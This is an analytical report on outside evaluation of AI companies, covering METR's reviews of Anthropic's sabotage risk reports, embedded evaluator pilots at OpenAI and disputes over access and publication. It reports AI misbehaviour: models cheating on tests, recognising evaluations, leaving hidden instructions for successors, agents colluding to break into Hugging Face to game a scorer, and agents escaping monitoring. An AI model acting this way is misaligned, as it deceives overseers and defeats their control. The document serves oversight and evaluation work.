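| Non-public material | Unredacted draft, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted draft, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some results of monitoring for faster research, material from the previous review |
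| METR on the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees, but finds the evidence inadequate |
| Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed, in anticipation of changes |

METR rates each major claim separately on its evidence, its reasoning and how much METR agrees with it, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is poor. It also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one adds real uncertainty without overturning it, and a critical one would probably affect it. METR marked no issue as critical in any of these three reviews.

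### The pilot: a mistake found by asking

Anthropic defines sabotage as harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The pilot report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic's general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

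METR began its review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Early on, it asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to depend on. Several concerned the model's written reasoning. If training had penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour, the model might have learnt to leave such thoughts out, making its reasoning look more innocent than it should.

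Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had no access to the training records, but its question was specific enough to prompt Anthropic to check them.

The episode also shows how much the method depends on the company. Anthropic did the checking, and METR had little way to tell whether the second answer was complete. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether they would give the same account. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before it published, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more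 computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although this estimate was part of the case that the new model was not dramatically more capable.

METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model as limited as Opus 4 would have to plan any deception in writing, where monitors could notice it. METR thought deception could be more like an instinct, which needs no written plan. Anthropic had trained the model against the cheating it caught, which might have taught the model to cheat without writing about it. The model might also have learnt to recognise tests without writing about it, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

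METR nevertheless considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Its agreement therefore depended partly on those limits, and that reason becomes weaker with each new model.

Other objections concerned missing steps in the argument. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning a future model's training data, so readers could not tell whether Opus 4 could do either. It had also cited trials in which auditors found flaws that researchers had planted in a model. METR replied that those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so the auditors' success was weak evidence that they would find a rare or subtle one.

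### Opus 4.6: several claims with the same weakness

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's alignment tests may not have been sensitive enough. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Tests elsewhere had also found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In METR's own tests, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five. The comparison is rough because METR used a different set-up and different ways of detecting cheating for each model. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

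This doubt affected other parts of the argument, because Anthropic had relied on the same alignment assessment to dismiss three of the eight forms of sabotage in the report. A shared flaw weakens such an argument just as it weakens a second audit by a similar AI system. To use invented figures, if three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and the misses were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. A 5% chance that the model recognises all the tests, and so passes them, would raise that to about 5%. Looking for such shared dependence is one of the most useful things a reviewer can do, and it requires no access to the model.

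METR's second objection was that Anthropic gave little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped some of its objections. One was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of misalignment, when other stages of training could also produce it. Another was that Anthropic should state, in testable form, which abilities sabotage would require. In the second version of its review, METR still complained that the report made few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the first draft, which shows the state of the report before METR's criticism.

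METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore came too late to inform the release decision, and it used the results of that decision as evidence. Weeks of public use would reveal frequent, clumsy misbehaviour, but might not reveal rare, strategically timed misbehaviour inside Anthropic.

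### Automated research: the survey of 16 employees

The next review focused on the survey. Anthropic's February report covered the risk that AI could take over research and make dangerous technology advance too fast to control. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, and because AI research was a good early indicator for other fields. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on the survey to support the claim about entry-level researchers.

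The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that this answer could mean anything from 0% to 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the result would not have shown that the chance was very low.

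Three of the 16 initially thought such a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But following up only on the worrying answers corrects mistakes in just one direction, because the company would not have contacted an employee who had carelessly ticked "unlikely". METR also suspected that the survey's title and wording encouraged reassuring answers, and its own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

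Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR repeated Anthropic's claim that all five changed their answers after the follow-up. It later learnt from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. The difference is small, but it shows how a reviewer who relies on a company's summary can repeat the company's error. METR removed this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. As in March, METR (2026) advises readers to use the original.

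A broader objection was that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation, because AI could speed up research dramatically without it. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while humans chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR wrote that, with only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. Citing METR's agreement as support for Anthropic's evidence would misrepresent the review.

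The agreement was also narrow, covering only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had its first models of the more powerful Mythos class in February and did not make them generally available until June (reprinted in thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). METR finished its review in late April and said that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. By then, the more important question was what Anthropic's researchers could do with Mythos, which public experience with Opus 4.6 could not show.

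### OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss

OpenAI had outsiders critique, but not repeat, its retraining experiments on the downloadable gpt-oss models. The experiments tested whether someone with bad intentions could raise the models' capability in biology or cybersecurity to "High", a danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of test runs and details of how it had retrained the models, and collected structured recommendations on both. The recommendations led to changes in the final retraining procedure. In its later account of the process, OpenAI did not say how many recommendations it adopted or declined. Those counts would not be very informative anyway, because one rejected suggestion about how to train the model could matter more than ten accepted ones about presentation.

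The gpt-oss reviewers had an advantage over METR because they could change the experiment itself, while METR largely criticised an argument about work already done. But the gpt-oss reviewers could not find out what a better attempt at retraining the model would have achieved. OpenAI was making a claim about the worst an attacker could do, and the reliability of that claim depends on how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous. A company that hopes to release a model has little incentive to keep looking for a more dangerous way to retrain it. Even one outside retraining run, with data the reviewers had chosen, would have partly tested OpenAI's claim.

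### METR's Frontier Risk Report

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) gives METR's own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers the AI agents that these companies use internally, which outsiders don't normally see. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving.

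METR added published research and results from its own tests of these models and public ones. It also used findings from a stress test of monitoring at Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had started as a separate project. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public information could appear in the public report, and METR wrote it.

METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. In its *Progress Report*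 (2026), METR calls its own assessment the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date.

Unlike in the earlier reviews, METR assessed each company as a whole during a fixed period, regardless of which models it had released. In principle, this closes the gap in the February review, which did not cover the company's strongest models. In another change, the four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication for information only.

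METR also let any company leave silently at any point before it had approved non-public information for the report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies and that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it makes the public findings less useful to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first.

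METR's summary gives no probabilities for its main conclusions. "Plausibly" might mean 5% to one reader and 50% to another, which is roughly the range METR objected to in Anthropic's survey. This caution has some merit, because a figure for an event nobody has yet observed would involve a good deal of guesswork. But even a rough probability range would let readers compare this assessment with the one METR tentatively plans for late 2026, and eventually judge how accurate METR has been.

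### A review and an assessment of the same company

In autumn 2026, METR used both methods on Anthropic. It reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

METR had far more information about automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and allowed METR to interview employees. On 5 November, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written in August and a separate document with its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

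The first is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

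METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself. The estimate is uncertain, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At the low end, Anthropic would make a year's progress at the earlier rate in about nine months, and at the high end in four. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the estimate is less likely to reflect what they expected to find.

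In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He also accepted that Anthropic's redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

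### What agreement is worth

A reviewer's agreement with a company's risk report is more reassuring if the reviewer would rarely agree when the company was wrong. Suppose a company reports that a risk is low, a reader thinks this is 90% likely to be true, and a reviewer would agree 95% of the time if it is. A reviewer that sees only what the company provides might agree 60% of the time even when the risk is not low, so its agreement would raise the reader's confidence only from 90% to about 93%. If a reviewer with its own tests and broad access would agree just 10% of the time when the risk is not low, its agreement would raise the reader's confidence to about 99%.

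Disagreement has a larger effect, and even with the first reviewer it would lower the reader's confidence from 90% to about 53%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for METR or anyone else. METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion in all three of the earlier reviews, and no known disaster has proved those conclusions wrong. But those may have been easy cases, because the models were probably too weak to do what Anthropic was trying to rule out. We can learn little from them about how often METR would be wrong in a closer case.

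For now, the specific objections in a review are more informative than the verdict. Reviewers can also find some kinds of error much more easily than others. METR could see the faults in Anthropic's survey by reading the questions, but faults in an experiment are harder to see from a written account. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR considered a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR, which could not rerun the experiments, sensibly became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

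A company's choice of question can limit a review even if all the evidence is sound. In April, METR could see from the argument alone that Anthropic had ruled out full automation without addressing a dramatic speed-up. METR needed another six months, Anthropic's internal data and interviews with Anthropic staff to estimate the size of the speed-up.

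## Evaluators working inside the company

Some evaluators want to work inside AI companies for weeks or months, rather than rely only on interviews and data the companies supply. They could then examine how a company trains a model and how the model behaves before release.

Outside audits have usually taken place just before a company releases a finished model, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*. By then the company may have had the model for months, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos-class models. A test just before release is too late to prevent any damage the model does to the company's own systems or safety research during that time.

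Testing a finished model also reveals little about how it came to behave as it does. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving its future versions instructions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who could only query the released model would probably never have learnt of these instructions.

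Apollo Research argues that outsiders should routinely carry out "training-run assessments". They would examine checkpoints from different stages, the model's attempts at training tasks, the scores it received, and how the company responded to warning signs.

How a company responds to a test result affects how later results should be interpreted. In a hypothetical example, a model deceives testers in 8% of cases halfway through training. The company adds training that penalises deception, and the rate falls to 0.5%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learnt to recognise the tests. Someone who sees only the final rate has no particular reason to suspect the second explanation. With access to the training records, an evaluator can check whether the added examples closely resembled the tests. If they did, the low rate is much less reassuring.

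Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would gain if they became standard. Tests of finished models would still be needed, because a training process that looks sound on paper can produce a dangerous model. These tests are also much easier for a second team to repeat.

### Apollo's four claims

For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo starts from four specific safety claims and looks for evidence that would verify or falsify them. All four concern subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening the controls on its successors. From each claim, an evaluator can work out what would refute it and how they might wrongly accept it.

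| Claim | What would refute it | Why an evaluator might miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | A training task on which the model scored higher by getting around its controls | The evaluator may not have sampled that task |
| Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion | One test in which the model subverts its controls | The model may recognise the tests |
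| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's records | The records may be incomplete, or the model may have hidden the attempt |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A subversive act that left no sign in the model's reasoning | Someone first has to discover the act by other means |

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model has made ten attempts at subversion during internal use, and the evaluator's search has a 30% chance of catching each one. If each detection is independent of the others, the evaluator will miss all ten only about 3% of the time. If the model made two attempts, the evaluator will miss both 49% of the time. And if the model hides every attempt in the same way, ten attempts may be as easy to miss as one. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator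 has separately tested how well it can detect subversion.

Agreeing on the claims beforehand makes it harder for a company to change the standard after seeing the results, but it also limits what the evaluator can look for. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. If Apollo found signs of another danger, it might have no right to the records needed to investigate.

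### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract with METR.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits to OpenAI. The investigators planned to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and another two in the middle of the month. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, which they took up on the second. They then reported that the data were incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them a broader set.

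By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigation changed the public understanding of the incident. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. It also found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

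Three people were on site for six days, so each would have had to read more than 70 very long transcripts a day to get through them all. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents and warned in the report that these were often unreliable. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. In The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents under investigation.

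The analysis used AI models similar to those involved in the attack, which is a serious weakness because similar models may make the same mistakes. Humans can still estimate the error rate by reading a random sample of transcripts and comparing their conclusions with the AI's. Sampling works better for counting common behaviour than for finding a single decisive message among tens of thousands.

OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything METR read dated from the last week of that period. The Indian Express reports that the agents had been hacking through various systems for about two months. METR's 91-page report did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months in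 less depth. METR did not see that report before publication and had no remit to check it, so for most of the two months the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's account.

The investigation explained what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would behave this way. METR had called for investigations of both questions shortly after the incident became public. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved, analyse their training data, and trace misbehaviour to its causes in training.

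### From the September commitments to the agreements

On 12 September 2026, Amodei set a much higher standard of access by promising that Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

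Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic argues that it can't publish all the evidence about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators with deep access can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

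METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating came only partly from this programme, because Anthropic supplied data for it over about 11 weeks, most of which must have come before the October announcement. Anthropic itself describes the access as "employee-like". Whether that description is accurate depends mainly on whether METR can read internal messages and approach any employee without asking the company first. Critics have the same question about OpenAI's programme.

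OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. According to ITPro, OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", a weaker commitment than employee-like access. The four agreements differ considerably, and OpenAI described METR's and Goodfire's terms only loosely.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | What do the models' internal workings reveal during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? |
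| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Staff | Six | – | Embedded staff, each approved by OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data, code, test results and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from the chosen run | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, with their written reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents | Models' internals and training runs, through Goodfire's own software |
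| Contact with employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | – | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Exclusions | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Other training runs, in the first phase | Tests OpenAI does not select; published results on unreleased models | – |

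If all six Apollo researchers work full time, they will spend about 500 working days on the pilot, compared with the 18 spent on site for the Hugging Face investigation. That should let them read far more of the evidence themselves, though they too may need AI to search the largest datasets.

METR can set its own priorities, choose what to search for and devise its own experiments, but only for one training run. Choosing the largest run makes sense because it may produce the most capable model. But OpenAI knows which run METR is examining and could take more care with it than with the others.

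Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an independent evaluation. thezvi compares it to contract work for OpenAI and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That is some evidence of its independence, but OpenAI may make another offer.

### Scope, security and disputes

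OpenAI has the final say on scope in at least two of the pilots. Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if supplying it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

That promise is hard to enforce, since the same document can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. For instance, a record showing that OpenAI's scoring rules had rewarded deception would also reveal how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could have legitimate grounds for withholding it and also want to hide the unfavourable finding. One remedy would be to list every withheld item and the reason for withholding it, so that somebody outside the team under evaluation could check the list against the originals.

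On-site security is meant to stop evaluators from taking confidential information with them. Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices on its devices, although they can run some of their own tests and software. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, METR and Redwood worked under stricter conditions when they tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in July and August. They had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the premises, and they found several flaws in the monitoring. Escorts may reduce the risk of theft, but they also see which employees the evaluators talk to, and an employee would be unlikely to raise a complaint about a manager in front of them.

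If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or another condition, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can go to the committee directly if the earlier steps don't resolve the problem. This is better than leaving the decision to the researchers whose work Transluce is judging. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings.

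Still, the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, and the appeal process has no outside arbitrator. The process may also be too slow for a six-week pilot. A three-week appeal would use up half of Transluce's time, even if Transluce won. A deadline of a few days for each decision would help, as would extending the pilot by however long OpenAI took to decide.

### Criticism and replies

OpenAI's pilots fall short of employee-like access, as Transluce itself acknowledges. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the four evaluators have very narrow access and that only two seem really able to talk to employees. Even Apollo can't talk freely to every employee. If one who isn't on the approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

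She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These can be better evidence than interviews because staff wrote them before they knew an evaluator would ask. They can also mention a system that the evaluator would not have thought to request. In the Facebook election studies, the outside academics learnt from a Meta researcher's remark that network data might have been available to them after all.

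A company's internal messages contain personal matters, customer information and business plans, so it has good reasons not to show evaluators all of them. It could give evaluators access only to the channels about the training run or safeguard in question. It could also let them search messages with an AI model that returns only the relevant passages. Anthropic has already given its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages to review the company's August risk report. The evaluators would need to check the model's work by reading some of the channels themselves.

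Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator and for narrowing METR's work. In October METR had proposed a way to assess how badly a developer's agents might plausibly behave. METR argued that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that its agreement with METR is narrower than the proposal. Setting different terms makes it easier for a company to give the least access to the evaluator it finds most troublesome, though terms can reasonably differ, since someone who studies a model's internals needs different access from someone who reviews its tests.

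OpenAI says there is a lack of standards for such work and expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says evaluators are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI also says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request a formal statement confirming something they have learnt informally.

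Two of the evaluators accept the limits for now. Apollo, which wants employee-level access, calls its pilot an ambitious first step. Transluce, in agreement with OpenAI, intends to carry out a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though the details aren't final.

Employee-like access is a vague standard, because employees of a large company don't all see the same things. Transluce's staff will have access to an unreleased model, which a junior engineer might not, but they won't have Slack, as the engineer might. Still, the critics are right about the most important difference, which is that employees can ask a colleague an unplanned question and follow up on the answer. An evaluator who needs permission for each conversation will learn mostly about what the company expected to be asked.

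### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, while still finalising these agreements, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI did not tell him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much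 to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dismissed researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an internal investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their letter, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

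Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, finds in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He bases this partly on OpenAI's record. Few of those outsiders can have seen the evidence, so their opinion is weak support for the researchers' account. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused the three of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Both sides agree that at least some of the three talked to such organisations, but they disagree about whether anyone broke the rules in doing so and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals.

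The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and in November it named METR as one of four evaluators.

They also warned that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking openly. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Staff know that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues partly over their handling of sensitive information, but not exactly what those colleagues did. An employee who doesn't know what is allowed will probably avoid some conversations that OpenAI would have permitted. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing individuals by publishing the general rules on what staff may tell an approved evaluator.

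Apollo's terms add to the problem, because an employee who isn't on the approved list can't raise a concern in any detail without OpenAI finding out. A protected channel would let any employee speak privately to the evaluators about anything within the evaluation's scope. The company would promise not to punish employees who used it in good faith. The evaluators would keep names confidential and look for records that confirmed what they heard.

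OpenAI could fairly object that someone might use such a channel to disguise a real leak. The risk is smaller with embedded evaluators than with other outsiders, because OpenAI has already approved them and they are bound to protect its confidential information. The rules could still forbid staff from handing over especially sensitive material, such as model weights, but let them tell the evaluators that a relevant document exists. The evaluators could then request it through the normal process.

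A private channel to staff may not be enough. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR could contact staff privately but managed only one interview. Evaluators would do better to choose some interviewees at random from the staff list. They would then hear from people who would not volunteer, and nobody could infer from an interview that the employee had made a complaint.

### Whether long contact weakens judgement

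Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may start to see problems the way the staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite research on auditors that suggests this could happen, but there is little direct evidence yet on AI evaluators because embedding them in companies is so new.

In the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that it knew its investigation might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The investigators had spent only six days on site, so the pressure can't have come mainly from long contact with the company. METR was thinking about future cooperation, which matters to an evaluator however short its visits are.

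More time can also improve an evaluator's judgement. METR's investigators first thought that a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. They learnt only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. If they had left after the planned two days, they might have published the mistake.

Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on its evaluation. Such a rule doesn't cover friendship or habit. In Gujarat, rules limiting how long a firm could audit the same plant did not prevent false reports. A better safeguard against long contact would be to have some evaluators gather evidence inside the company and others, who had never worked there, decide how much it proved. The company would have to let more people see confidential evidence, but the second group could read it in a secure room over a few days.

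Even if the work were divided, an organisation would still want to be invited back. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while negotiating access for the larger assessment due to follow. OpenAI could remove much of that pressure by settling the terms of the larger assessment before it sees the pilot's results.

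## Who decides what is published

After an evaluator reaches its conclusions, the company may still control how much of them the public can read. It may have the right to comment on a draft, delay publication, redact evidence or veto the conclusions. A contract can combine several of these powers under one name. For example, the "publication review" that METR accepted for its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report covered both redaction and a general veto.

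### Comment, delay, redaction and veto

A company that comments on a draft can correct mistakes that outsiders easily make, such as confusing two versions of a model. It can also ask for so many small changes of tone that a serious finding reads like a routine one. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but readers can't judge how much the emphasis changed without seeing the earlier draft.

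Delaying publication is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that someone could still exploit. In the monitoring exercise that ended on 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They announced this on 22 October, and by then OpenAI had told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, The Straits Times reports. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

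OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* requires people who report ordinary security bugs to keep the details confidential until the company's security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Ninety days would be a long wait for a finding about how a model behaves. Anthropic, for example, publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a finding held back that long might appear after the next report, when Anthropic could say it concerned an old model.

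Companies usually redact evidence to protect trade secrets or security, and sometimes to protect the privacy of users and staff. The harm depends on which details they remove. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that a high score might block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. OpenAI published both results. If it had redacted the second as confidential, the report would still have been accurate but much too reassuring.

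A veto over conclusions is the hardest kind to justify. A company might want one in case the evaluator is incompetent, or in case the conclusion itself would help an attacker. But it could respond to an incompetent report by publishing a reply, and it could usually avoid helping an attacker by redacting the dangerous detail. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because an evaluator who knows the company can block publication has a reason to write something it won't block.

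Anthropic had a veto over the Opus 4.6 review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said the veto was there because the two sides were still piloting the process, and it wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

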